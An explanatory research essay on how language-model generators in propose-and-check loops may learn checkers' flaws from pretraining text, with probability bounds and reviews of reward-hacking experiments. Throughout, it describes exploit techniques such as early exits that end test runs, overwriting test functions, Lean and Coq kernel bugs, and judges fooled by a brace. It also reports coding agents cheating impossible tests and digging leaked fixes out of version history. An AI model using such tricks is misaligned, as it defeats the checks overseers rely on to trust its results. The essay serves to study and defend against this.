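# Proposal generators that know their checkers' weaknesses from pretraining text

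## Generators, checkers, and how a generator comes to know a checker's flaws

Propose-and-check is a way to get reliable results from an unreliable source. A proposal generator produces candidate programs, proofs, plans or designs, and a separate checker accepts or rejects each one. The generator today is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The checker may be a test suite, a proof assistant, a simulator, or a second language model acting as judge. Users don't have to trust the generator or understand how it arrives at its candidates, because they use only those the checker has passed. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) calls the two parts a statistical proposer and a deductive verifier, and treats current AI systems for coding and mathematics as loops of this kind. *Provably Complete Generalized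 Planning with LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier systems for writing verified programs and finds the same division of labour, with the guarantee coming from the external, trusted verifier.

The design depends entirely on the checker, and checkers have flaws. A flaw does limited harm if the generator would find it only by accident, but it may do much more if the generator's training text describes it. The design implicitly assumes that the generator's proposals carry no information about where the checker errs, yet people who build and use checkers describe their flaws publicly, in the kind of text language models train on.

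### Three checkers at work

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding models, uses a test suite as its checker. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the model receives a bug report and the code repository as it stood before the bug was fixed, and writes a patch. A test harness (the code that runs a submitted program, applies the tests and reports the result) then runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that passed before, which should still pass. If they all pass, the patch counts as a solution, even if no one has read it.

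Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Its small core, the kernel, checks every completed proof. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes Lean's output as binary, since either the kernel accepts the proof or Lean returns an error.

Suppose the checker is a simulator, and an engineer wants a gait for a four-legged robot. The generator proposes motor commands, a physics engine simulates them, and the score is the distance the robot covers. Physics engines only approximate real motion. According to its documentation, MuJoCo, an engine common in robotics research, computes the accelerations at one instant, advances the whole state by a fixed timestep, and repeats. The score therefore measures how well the gait works in the approximation. Unlike Lean's yes or no, the score is a number, so someone has to pick a threshold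 or take the highest-scoring gait, which may rank first because of the engine's errors.

A false accept is a bad proposal that the checker passes. False accepts are common in ordinary use. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts at coding tasks from the data behind the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. Many were presumably honest mistakes that the tests were too limited to catch.

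An exploit is a proposal, or a pattern in proposals, that passes because of a flaw in the checker rather than on merit. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it. The proof was worthless because it used a bug in how Lean's kernel handles one class of definitions, as the Lean developers explain in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Judging models can fail much more crudely. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured one that accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of mathematics problems.

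Two broader terms overlap with this one. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Specification gaming means nearly the same thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and gives the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework. If the copied homework is correct, the teacher who marks it right makes no false accept. Similarly, when a coding agent pastes in a published fix it found, the patch works, but the test suite has failed to measure what its users wanted to know.

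### What training does to a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each fragment of a very large body of text from the fragments before it. Most of its factual knowledge comes from this stage. It learns from bug reports in the same way as from textbooks. The text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and outsiders generally cannot find out whether it included a particular page.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, deliberately chosen set of examples, often requests paired with good answers. Small amounts of data can change a model's behaviour. Lyu and colleagues mixed exploit strings into 2,000 fine-tuning examples, with each string making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set, and the resulting models produced the more common strings more often. One variant, synthetic document finetuning, adds chosen information to a model by training it on generated texts that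 resemble pretraining documents. Researchers use it as a stand-in for repeating pretraining, which is far too expensive for an experiment.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts rather than copying example answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the scorer is a checker, its verdict is the reward, so a false accept gets the same reward as a sound solution. But this training can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally. According to Lyu and colleagues, the model has to sample the pattern and the judge has to reward it. In the method they used, the model answers each problem several times and training compares the answers with one another. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only success in its group, and training then reinforces it especially strongly. The first sample of an exploit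 can come from something the model learned from text and would otherwise act on very rarely.

### Where the flaws are written down

Maintainers record flaws in issue trackers, release notes and manuals because users need to know which results to distrust. Researchers also describe flaws in papers, and users discuss them in forum threads. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a page of release notes, reports that the kernel mishandled "nested inductive types with phantom type parameters", which let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement. It also points to the issue and the fix. An entry in the issue tracker of the software company Red Hat names the faulty function in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and explains how a definition that never terminates gets past it and yields a proof of a falsehood. The *Simulation Stability Checklist* in the manual for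 the physics engine DART warns that simulated velocities can run off to infinity when the timestep is too large for a stiff mechanism, and that contacts can inject energy. The checklist is meant to help with debugging, but someone who wanted to gain energy from nothing in a simulator could also use it.

Some bug records include a way to trigger the bug. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, a running list of serious bugs since version 8.0, gives each bug's component and affected versions, along with an "exploit" field and a "risk" field. The exploit field often names a file in Coq's own test suite that triggers the bug. The copy that accompanies version 8.20 lists six entries under "Non fixed bugs". The risk field describes one bug as "unprobable by chance" and says another requires code that is unlikely to appear in a non-malicious plugin. These ratings assume that users would trigger the bugs only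 by accident, which is reasonable for mathematicians but doubtful for a generator trained on the file.

*Specification gaming examples in AI* introduced a master list, intended to be comprehensive, of cases that had been scattered across several smaller lists. Such a list can show how simulators and scoring functions tend to fail, even if it contains nothing about the checker a particular generator faces.

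### Four routes to an exploit

The first route is recall, in which the generator produces an exploit because its training text described or showed it. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws, reports an apparent case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a working attack on the file-sharing program ownCloud that reconstructed a login bypass that had been public since November 2023, more than two years before the model's training cutoff. *MobileCybench* counts this as building an exploit but not as a discovery. The target was ordinary software rather than a checker, but it is equally hard in both cases to tell whether an exploit was recalled. The dates show only that the model could have read about the bypass.

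A generator can also read what it needs at run time. Coding agents usually have a command line and a copy of the repository, and sometimes web access. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reviewed how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max got its answers on a coding benchmark. In 57% of the trajectories, the model found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's version history. These agents were looking up answers, but an agent can just as easily open a grading script left in its working directory.

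A generator may also work out an exploit by reasoning about the checker or by trying things. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with using the company's internal models to report a flaw in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits from it. A generator cannot recall a flaw that nobody has yet reported, though knowledge of how other kernels have failed may well have helped here.

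The last route is reinforcement, where training on a checker's verdicts makes the exploit a habit. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) thinks this happened to frontier coding models. Gui gave them 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM in a sandbox with no network and no later commits. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the version history, then in git's raw storage, then across the whole filesystem. Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" from training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the traces don't show where the habit came from, and a model could have seen the same trick described in its pretraining text.

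In practice, a model can use several of these routes at once. It might recall that an early exit call can end a test run before any test fails, read the harness to see whether this one is vulnerable, and do both more readily because training rewarded the trick. So it is more useful to ask which factor, if removed, would have stopped the exploit than to assign the exploit to one route.

### Observations that tell the routes apart

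Each row below changes one thing and gives what should happen to the exploit if a single route is responsible for it.

| Change | Recalled | Read at run time | Worked out | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw became public only after the cutoff | Rate falls | No change | No change | No change, if the training checker had the flaw |
| Source code and documentation hidden | No change | Rate falls | Rate falls, unless the generator can probe the checker | No change |
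| Names changed, flaw kept | Rate falls if memory depends on the names | No change | No change | Little change |
| Harness rebuilt with a different flaw | Old exploit appears and fails | New flaw found | New flaw found | Old exploit appears and fails |
| Twin model trained without the text | Rate falls | No change | No change | Rate falls if the text supplied the first samples |
| Same model before training on verdicts | No change | No change | No change | Rate falls |

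The first comparison is easy to run because publication dates are public. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) applied it to an agent that reproduces known Linux bugs without internet access. At one reasoning setting, the agent succeeded on 48.3% of bugs disclosed before the model's cutoff and 45.2% of those disclosed after it. At a higher setting, the rates were 58.6% and 52.4%. The researchers first checked that a particularly hard class of bug was about equally common in both groups. Drops this small suggest that memory of specific write-ups accounts for little of the agent's success.

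The method has weaknesses. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three distinct flaws published after the relevant cutoffs, and they recurred across models. A pooled rate would therefore count the same flaws repeatedly and mix the effect of recency with that of difficulty. *MobileCybench* adds that a vendor's advisory can precede the official publication date, and that an agent may still be able to access a later advisory at run time. Comparing dates also doesn't account for what a model remembers about similar flaws. Coq's list has an entry for missing constraints in a feature called template polymorphism, followed by one headed "more template polymorphism missing constraints". A model that had read about the first would find the second more easily, even if the second was published after its cutoff.

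Hiding a checker's source gives a clearer signal of what a model remembers about it. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) tested whether models could name the files that a fix would touch when given so little context that the task should have been impossible. The models did about six times better on SWE-bench Verified than on comparison benchmarks, which suggests memory. They remembered answers rather than a checker's flaws, but the same design would work with a checker's source withheld. *Countdown-Code* (2026) did the opposite by adding an instruction to the prompt during training that pointed two small models to a loophole. They used it nearly every time, but the behaviour almost disappeared without the instruction.

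*AgentXploit* (2026) applies the renaming test by removing identifiers, comments and original file paths from vulnerable code while keeping the vulnerability. If an attack still works, it did not depend on the model recognising those details. *AgentXploit* acknowledges that memorised coding patterns or attack strategies may still contribute. A rebuilt harness is a better test of those than renaming.

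*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* comes closest to a controlled experiment. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained copies of the same models on two sets of generated documents, one in which Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its reward and one in which it never does. Both sets used the relevant vocabulary about equally often, so any difference in behaviour should come from what the documents claim, not their topic. But the documents contain no demonstrations of reward hacking, so the copies differ in what they have read about models' habits and hardly at all in which exploits they know.

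The final row of the table is hard to fill in for current models because nearly all of them have already been through reinforcement learning. For this reason, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses models from late 2024, which it treats as the last generation before training on checkers' verdicts became standard. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a different control. It trains some models in a coding environment with known loopholes and others in the same environment with the loopholes patched.

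### Knowing an exploit, carrying it out, and tending to use it

A model that can describe a flaw may be unable to exploit it. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* asked agents to attack operating-system kernels and achieve a set effect, such as reading eight bytes from a randomly chosen address. The agents succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts without a worked example of the flaw, and in 113 of 495 with one. This gap between describing a flaw and exploiting it varies by exploit, since some, such as sending a judge a single brace, require no skill.

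An agent's ability to cheat a checker and its tendency to do so need different measurements. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) measures ability. Researchers told agents to look for ways to pass the checker without doing the task, and after more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, they confirmed that 331 of the tasks were hackable. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes close to measuring what agents do without being asked to cheat. Its tests conflict with the stated task, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model in that comparison, cheated on 54.0% of one set of tasks, under prompts that the researchers had written to reduce cheating.

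A model's propensity for an exploit is the rate at which it produces that exploit when sampled normally. This rate can be tiny even when the model knows the exploit completely. In one test, Hu and colleagues put the grading code into the prompt, with comments that described its flaw. The model trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. The same model without those documents tried in 0.02% and never succeeded. A 0.03% success rate is negligible for a single answer, but a search that drew 100,000 candidates at that rate would produce about 30 exploits that pass the checker.

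## Why a limit on search assumes a generator that does not know the flaws

If an exploit is rare enough to matter only in a large search, an obvious precaution is to keep the search small. This is easy and works without anyone knowing what the exploits are. But it relies on exploits already being rare among the proposals, which people usually expect because the generator has no information about where the checker errs.

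The idea that limited optimisation limits the damage from a faulty score is at least a decade old. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalised it as a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top thousandth, instead of taking the best. This makes any action at most a thousand times likelier than it was in the pool, so if disastrous actions are rare enough there, the quantilizer will seldom pick one. The same thousandfold limit applies to drawing a thousand proposals and keeping the highest-scoring one. Both methods depend on disastrous actions being rare in the pool, which here consists of whatever a language model tends to write.

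### The argument, premise by premise

Let $q$ be the chance that a single proposal is bad and the checker accepts it anyway. The argument then runs:

1. For a single proposal, $q$ is very small.
2. The system draws only $n$ proposals, and $n$ is modest.
3. $q$ stays the same from draw to draw, so the generator isn't learning from rejections how to get past the checker.
4. Therefore the system will probably not accept any bad proposal.

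If the $n$ draws are independent, the chance of at least one false accept is $1-(1-q)^n$, which is never more than $nq$. With $q$ at one in a million and $n$ at 1,000, the chance is at most one in a thousand. The bound $nq$ holds even if the draws aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. Repeated proposals only lower the chance of at least one false accept.

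Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a current version of the argument for systems that sample many answers and submit one that a verifier has accepted. Suppose the generator is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Compared with a verifier that accepts no wrong answers, the chance of submitting a correct answer drops by at most $n$ times the average $f$. So small budgets behave almost as if the verifier were perfect. With large budgets, success levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct:

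$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

The share of accepted answers that are correct depends heavily on how hard the task is. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one in a thousand wrong answers. If the generator solves the task once in 100 tries, about 91% of accepted answers are correct. If it solves the task once in 10,000 tries, only about 9% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that for tasks where nothing passes until the $N$th sample, the expected share of false accepts rises strictly with $N$. When human experts rechecked accepted answers for the paper, the share of false accepts also rose with the number of samples needed. A system that retries until something passes therefore retries most on the tasks where an accepted answer is least likely to be correct.

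*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives a practical version of the same advice. Resampling can't lower a verifier's chance of a false accept, and when the paper penalized false accepts, the best number of attempts was often below 10. This is a good reason to limit search even when the generator doesn't know the verifier's flaws.

Premise 1 is harder to secure. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a preprint on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, shows that a checker's false-accept rate can be measured once and used for any generator only if the checker's errors are independent of the generator's, given whether an answer is correct. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by a fixed ratio, the checker's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its rate for wrong ones. For a generator that is right 10% of the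 time and a checker that accepts all right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1,000, and accepted answers are about 99% reliable. If 1% of the wrong answers contain an exploit that always passes the same checker, the ratio falls to about 91, and reliability falls to 91%.

Even without exploits, the false-accept rate depends on the generator as well as the checker, so a rate measured with one generator can be wrong for the next. Stroebl and colleagues found that the rate correlated strongly with a model's accuracy on two standard sets of programming problems. The tests in those sets cover only some of what a program should do, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already warned that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers. Iyengar found the same dependence on three benchmarks, where verifiers accepted more of the wrong answers as generators became more capable. For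 verifiers that give a score, the position of the acceptance threshold accounted for this. These results don't suggest that the stronger models knew about flaws in the tests. Their mistakes may just be more plausible.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. False accepts may be just as uneven, so even if the average $q$ is small, there could be a few tasks where nearly everything that passes is bad.

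### Splitting the risk by exploit

A single number $q$ hides what knowledge changes. Sort all bad proposals into types, with honest mistakes as one of them. For type $i$, let $\pi_i$ be the generator's propensity and $a_i$ the chance that the checker accepts a proposal of that type. Then

$$q = \sum_i \pi_i a_i.$$

Each product is the exposure for that type, and $n$ times the sum is the expected number of false accepts. Here are some invented numbers for a test suite:

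| Type of bad proposal | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Early exit that ends the run before any test fails | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Edit to a test file that the harness restores before grading | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Honest mistakes are 3,000 times as common as early exits but contribute less than a third as much exposure. Edits to test files are the most conspicuous misbehaviour but contribute nothing. The total $q$ is 0.00013, so a search over 1,000 proposals would produce 0.13 false accepts on average. Researchers have measured real propensities for some starting models, and using those in the same sum would give a real estimate.

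The table supposes that the user knows the acceptance rates. Usually the user doesn't, since a user who knew which flaws the checker had would fix them. So consider the average exposure over all the checkers the user might have, given what the user knows:

$$E[\pi_i a_i] = E[\pi_i]\,E[a_i] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi_i, a_i)$$

If a generator has no information about the checker's flaws, it attempts each exploit equally often whether or not the exploit would work. The covariance between attempting an exploit and the exploit working is then zero, so the rate of successful exploits is the product of two small numbers: how often the exploit is attempted and how often it would work. A generator that has information about the flaws attempts an exploit more often where it works, which makes the covariance positive and the success rate higher than that product.

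Suppose an early exit fools one test harness in a thousand. An uninformed generator tries it in one proposal in a thousand, whatever the harness, so on average one proposal in a million fools its harness this way. An informed generator tries it in every proposal when the harness is vulnerable and never otherwise. Averaged over harnesses, it tries the exploit as often as the uninformed generator, but one proposal in a thousand succeeds. Counting attempts across many harnesses wouldn't reveal the difference, but checking whether the attempts are concentrated on vulnerable harnesses would.

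### How much a little knowledge can add

Suppose the checker's errors are unknown, and let $e$ be the highest chance, over all bad proposals, that the checker wrongly accepts a given one. If someone chooses the generator without any information about the errors, every bad proposal it might make has at most chance $e$ of passing. The expected $q$ is then at most $e$, and the chance of a false accept in $n$ draws is at most $ne$. The bound holds even for a very capable or hostile generator, because it cannot target errors it has no information about.

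The mathematics for a generator that does have information comes from statistics. A data analyst often sets aside a holdout set, which is data used only to test conclusions reached elsewhere. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about testing jelly beans of different colours for a link with acne. With enough colours, one of them will correlate with acne by chance at the usual significance level. An analyst who fixes the list of colours beforehand can correct for this, since if each of $n$ tests has chance $e$ of a fluke, the chance of any fluke is at most $ne$. The correction fails if the analyst chooses later tests after seeing earlier results on the same data, because those choices then depend on the data's flukes. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out how badly it can fail. Their results apply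 here if we treat the checker's errors as the flukes in the data and the generator's proposals as the analyst's hypotheses.

Their simplest result assumes that everything the generator knows about the errors fits into a message of $k$ bits. There are at most $2^k$ such messages. For any fixed message, the generator is one chosen in advance, so its chance of a false accept is at most $e$. Adding these chances over all the messages gives at most $2^k e$.

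Dwork and colleagues extend this to knowledge of any form through a quantity they call max-information. Write $S$ for the checker's errors and $Y$ for the generator. The max-information between them is the smallest $k$ such that, for every possible $s$ and $y$,

$$P[S = s \mid Y = y] \le 2^k\, P[S = s].$$

Learning which generator one has makes any particular set of errors at most $2^k$ times as likely as it was before. Any bad outcome is therefore at most $2^k$ times as likely as it would be if the generator and the errors were independent. An approximate version allows a larger leak with some small probability $\beta$ and adds $\beta$ to the bound.

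Suppose $e$ is one in a billion and the system draws 1,000 proposals. If the generator has no information about the checker's flaws, the chance of a false accept is at most one in a million. With 20 bits of information, the limit on the expected $q$ rises by a factor of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, to about 0.00105. A generator with exactly this $q$ has about a 65% chance of at least one false accept in 1,000 independent draws.

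Suppose exactly one of a billion bad proposals gets past the checker, and each is equally likely to be the one. A 20-bit hint can narrow the billion down to about 954. A generator that picks at random among those will probably find the right one within 1,000 tries, and is certain to if it never repeats a pick. A 30-bit hint could identify the proposal exactly, so even a limit of one draw wouldn't help.

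This is a worst case, because to reach the limit a generator would have to extract every bit of the hint, recognise that it applies to the checker at hand, and use every proposal to exploit it. The 0.03% success rate in Hu and colleagues' test suggests that a model that has read a bug report mostly keeps trying to solve the task. The figure of 20 bits is also invented, and there is no obvious way to measure $k$ for a real model. Still, the example shows that a short text can matter a lot. Twenty bits is less than three characters of plain text, which is shorter than the name of a triggering file in Coq's bug list.

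A low average leak isn't reassuring either. Mutual information, the more common measure, averages over cases, while max-information takes the worst one. Dwork and colleagues point out that low mutual information can't guarantee that bad events stay rare. By their formula, with $e$ at one in a billion, one bit of mutual information is compatible with a false-accept chance of about 1.7%, while one bit of max-information would allow two in a billion. The gap arises because a generator might have no information about the flaws in most cases and the complete exploit in a few. Pretraining text plausibly fits this pattern, since most checkers get no detailed write-up of their flaws and some get a file that triggers the bug.

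Bits of information about the checker's errors add up across successive sources, so ten bits from release notes and ten from a version number in the prompt could together multiply the risk by about a million. Rewriting, filtering or recombining a generator's output can't increase its information about the errors unless the process uses the checker or another source of information about it.

### Procedural and statistical independence

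People who call a generator independent of its checker may mean either of two things. Procedural independence means that nobody trained, tuned or selected the generator using the checker's verdicts. Statistical independence means that the generator's proposals carry no information about where the checker errs ($k = 0$ in the notation above).

Pretraining text can remove a generator's statistical independence from its checker without affecting its procedural independence. Suppose a model trained only to predict text is used to write proofs for Coq, and no one has ever run it against Coq or shown it a verdict. An auditor who asked only about procedure could confirm this from a complete training log and would be satisfied. But if the training text included Coq's list of critical bugs and the files that trigger them, the model may be more likely to propose the constructions that Coq mishandles.

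The same thing happens to holdout sets. An analyst may use the holdout only once, as textbooks recommend, and still get a worthless result if someone posted its contents online and the predictor trained on them.

A team can also break procedural independence without loosening the bound much. If a checker chooses between two finished generators, the choice conveys at most one bit, so the bound at most doubles. Training on a million verdicts could loosen it far more, since each verdict can convey up to a bit. Procedural independence is worth having because it closes a channel that could carry a lot of information, but it leaves other channels open, and the bound depends only on the total information from all channels.

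The two properties also differ in how they could be confirmed. Procedural independence depends on what a developer did, so records can show whether it holds. Confirming statistical independence would require knowing what the training text contained and what the model learned from it. That text can even include a checker's verdicts. If a user posts a false proof and reports that Lean accepted it, a later model can learn from that verdict without any developer having deliberately trained on it.

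Switching to a generator from another company may not help much. Iyengar found that the problem-by-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, models from different developers, correlate at 0.80. This result is only suggestive, because it concerns getting answers right rather than exploiting a checker, but models trained on much of the same public text have presumably learned about many of the same flaws.

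### Cases that strain the argument

A generator may not be independent of a flaw even if the flaw became public only after the generator's training cutoff. The flaw's write-up can't have contributed any bits, but if the checker is open source, the training text may have included its source code, which determines which bad proposals get through. In purely informational terms, a model that had memorised the code would have complete information about every flaw in it, including those that no person has noticed, but it would still need computation to find them.

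The max-information bound ignores how much work it takes to find a flaw, which is a weakness for this purpose. It treats a bug report and the code that contains the bug as equally informative, even though the report makes the bug easier to find. The kernel flaw in Lean that Daniel Selsam reported using OpenAI's internal models shows that a capable system can sometimes find a flaw without such a report. So for an unpublished flaw, the few-samples argument may hold for a generator that writes each proposal quickly and fail for one that first spends hours studying the code. Counting proposals doesn't capture this difference, because the second generator does most of its search before it proposes anything.

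The opposite case is a flaw that the generator knows but never uses. The model may have all the information it needs to exploit the flaw, so a bound based on that information is useless, but its propensity to do so is zero and so is its exposure. Only the bits that reach the proposals matter. Few samples still mean little exploitation, but this now depends on the generator's behaviour, which is easier to change than a lack of knowledge. In *Countdown-Code*, the behaviour appeared or disappeared depending on a single instruction. A new prompt, or training that rewards accepted proposals, could raise $\pi_i$ from zero without teaching the model anything new about the checker.

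A private checker that nobody has written about may still resemble a documented one. If the two share a flaw, an exploit written for the documented checker will work on the private one. Judging models do seem to share flaws. Iyengar reports that on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Knowing which answers fool one well-known judge would therefore help someone fool another that no one had described.

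Knowing a checker's flaws from pretraining changes the generator's prior more than the information it gets during search. If a flaw in the documented checker has a one-in-three chance of recurring in the private one, proposals that exploit it pass with probability one in three. The maximum pass probability over all bad proposals, $e$, therefore can't be one in a billion, even if the private checker is kept secret. Test harnesses and simulators with common ancestry probably share flaws in the same way, while proof kernels written separately may share fewer. Whether a second checker helps also depends on how much its flaws overlap with those of the first.

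### Whether a checker could have no exploits to find

If the checker had no exploits, it wouldn't matter what the generator knew. For world models, one class of checker, a theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) mostly rules this out. A world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that a planner can try them in the model first. The paper calls a world model exploitable if one policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) does better than another in the model but worse in reality. A robotics engineer who used such a model to choose between the two would pick the worse policy.

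Their main result is that every imperfect world model is exploitable if the set of policies contains at least one policy and all the policies sufficiently close to it. The two exceptions are when all policies have equal value under the model or in reality, and when the model ranks all policies in the same order as their real values, so its errors never affect a choice.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. For any policy, one direction of change improves performance fastest in the model, and one improves it fastest in reality. If these directions differ, some small step makes the policy better in the model and worse in reality, and the policies before and after that step form an exploiting pair. If the directions agree everywhere, all policies rank the same in the model and in reality, which is one of the exceptions. Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the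 theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. It covers the set of nearly deterministic policies as well.

The theorem does not cover finite sets of policies, so it does not apply to a generator that will only ever propose designs from a fixed list. Earlier work on the analogous problem of faulty reward functions found conditions under which a finite set is safe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that these conditions have no counterpart for faulty world models, but leave open whether any simple conditions exist.

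The definition also counts any reversal, however slight, and an engineer may not care about a difference of a millimetre. So they introduce a relaxed version, in which a model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if the two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model and by more than $\varepsilon$ the other way in reality. Under this definition safety is possible, provided the planner doesn't look too far ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the longest safe horizon is

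$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest gap, over all situations and actions, between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the true ones. It runs from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for a model that, in some situation, gives no probability to anything that can actually happen after some action. The horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead to which the planner gives weight. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and a reversal worth one step's maximum reward is tolerable, so that $\varepsilon$ is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting $\delta$ a hundredfold extends it to 101. The bound is tight because some pairs of model and reality become exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds it.

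The safe horizon holds for every set of policies, so even a generator that had memorised all of the simulator's errors couldn't produce a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ within it. A limit on the number of proposals doesn't give this protection, which is a reason to work on the checker's worst error before the search budget.

Because $\delta$ is a maximum, a single situation in which simulated contacts inject energy can determine its value for the whole simulator. In a deterministic simulator of a deterministic world, any error in predicting the next state, however small, makes $\delta$ equal 1 and shrinks the safe horizon to $1 + \varepsilon$. The results also assume finitely many states and actions, which physics engines don't have. For real simulators, the formula is more useful for showing how error and horizon trade off than for certifying a design.

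None of this determines how fast a search finds an exploit. The theorem establishes that an exploiting pair exists but gives no value for $q$, and the step used in its proof may be tiny, so the reversal may be tiny too. A simulator is exploitable under the definition whether one proposal in ten exploits an error or one in a trillion does. How long a search takes depends on how much of the policy set the serious exploits occupy and on where the generator concentrates its proposals. A generator trained on the simulator's troubleshooting guide could concentrate them on stiff mechanisms and long timesteps from its first draw.

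## Experiments that add descriptions of exploits to training text

Researchers could test whether reading about exploits leads a model to use them by training two copies of a model on the same text, adding descriptions of exploits for only one, and comparing how the copies behave. Few groups can afford to pretrain models for this, so most add the descriptions at the end, through synthetic document finetuning.

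Researchers write down a few claims they want the model to learn, usually as part of a description of a fictional world. A language model then suggests types of document in which those claims might appear, generates ideas for individual documents, and writes tens of thousands of them. *Shallow Beliefs* includes a sample, an invented magazine essay from April 2035 about how AI developers came to value loophole-hunting. The model under study trains on these documents as it would in pretraining, with no user requests or assistant replies. Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that about five million tokens (word fragments) of such text can be enough for a model to behave as if the claims were true, even on related questions and when someone argues against the claims.

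If the copies' training data differs only in these documents, the documents must have caused any difference in behaviour beyond chance variation between runs. It is harder to say how far the results apply to ordinary pretraining text.

### Documents about a model's habits

Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind, on reward hacking, in January 2025. They call it preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shared at a lab meeting. Researchers have since run experiments on several questions it left open.

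Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets of documents. The first set has 92.3 million tokens and describes Claude as never reward hacking, while the second has 149.9 million and describes it as doing so often. The second set is longer because it also covers three claims that tie reward-seeking to reward hacking. The extra length probably matters little, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training.

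Hu and colleagues trained several sizes of an internal model, up to one they call XL, and a base version of Anthropic's smaller model Haiku. They then gave the models tasks with some temptation to reward hack, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. A second model judged whether each response met a criterion for reward hacking, which for the phone review was exaggerating the phone's features, and whether the model being tested had reasoned in its scratchpad about maximising reward. The researchers had told the tested models that the scratchpad was hidden from oversight.

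| Share of responses | No added documents | "Never hacks" documents | "Often hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| XL: reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Haiku: reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| Haiku: attempts to overwrite the test function | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The last row comes from the test in which the prompt contained the grading code. That test used simple Python problems and came after a brief round of training that rewarded only correct formatting.

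The pattern has exceptions. The "often hacks" documents didn't increase hacking in the model called L, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The "never hacks" documents didn't reduce it in the smallest model, which had trouble staying on task at all.

These numbers measure a tendency to hack more than knowledge of how to do it. In the Python test, every copy's prompt described the flaw. The phone review requires no technique, and an innocent response can easily meet its criterion. The closest the documents come to describing a checker is the claim that Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable to reward hacking. A model that believed this might expect an exploit to succeed, but it would still have to find one.

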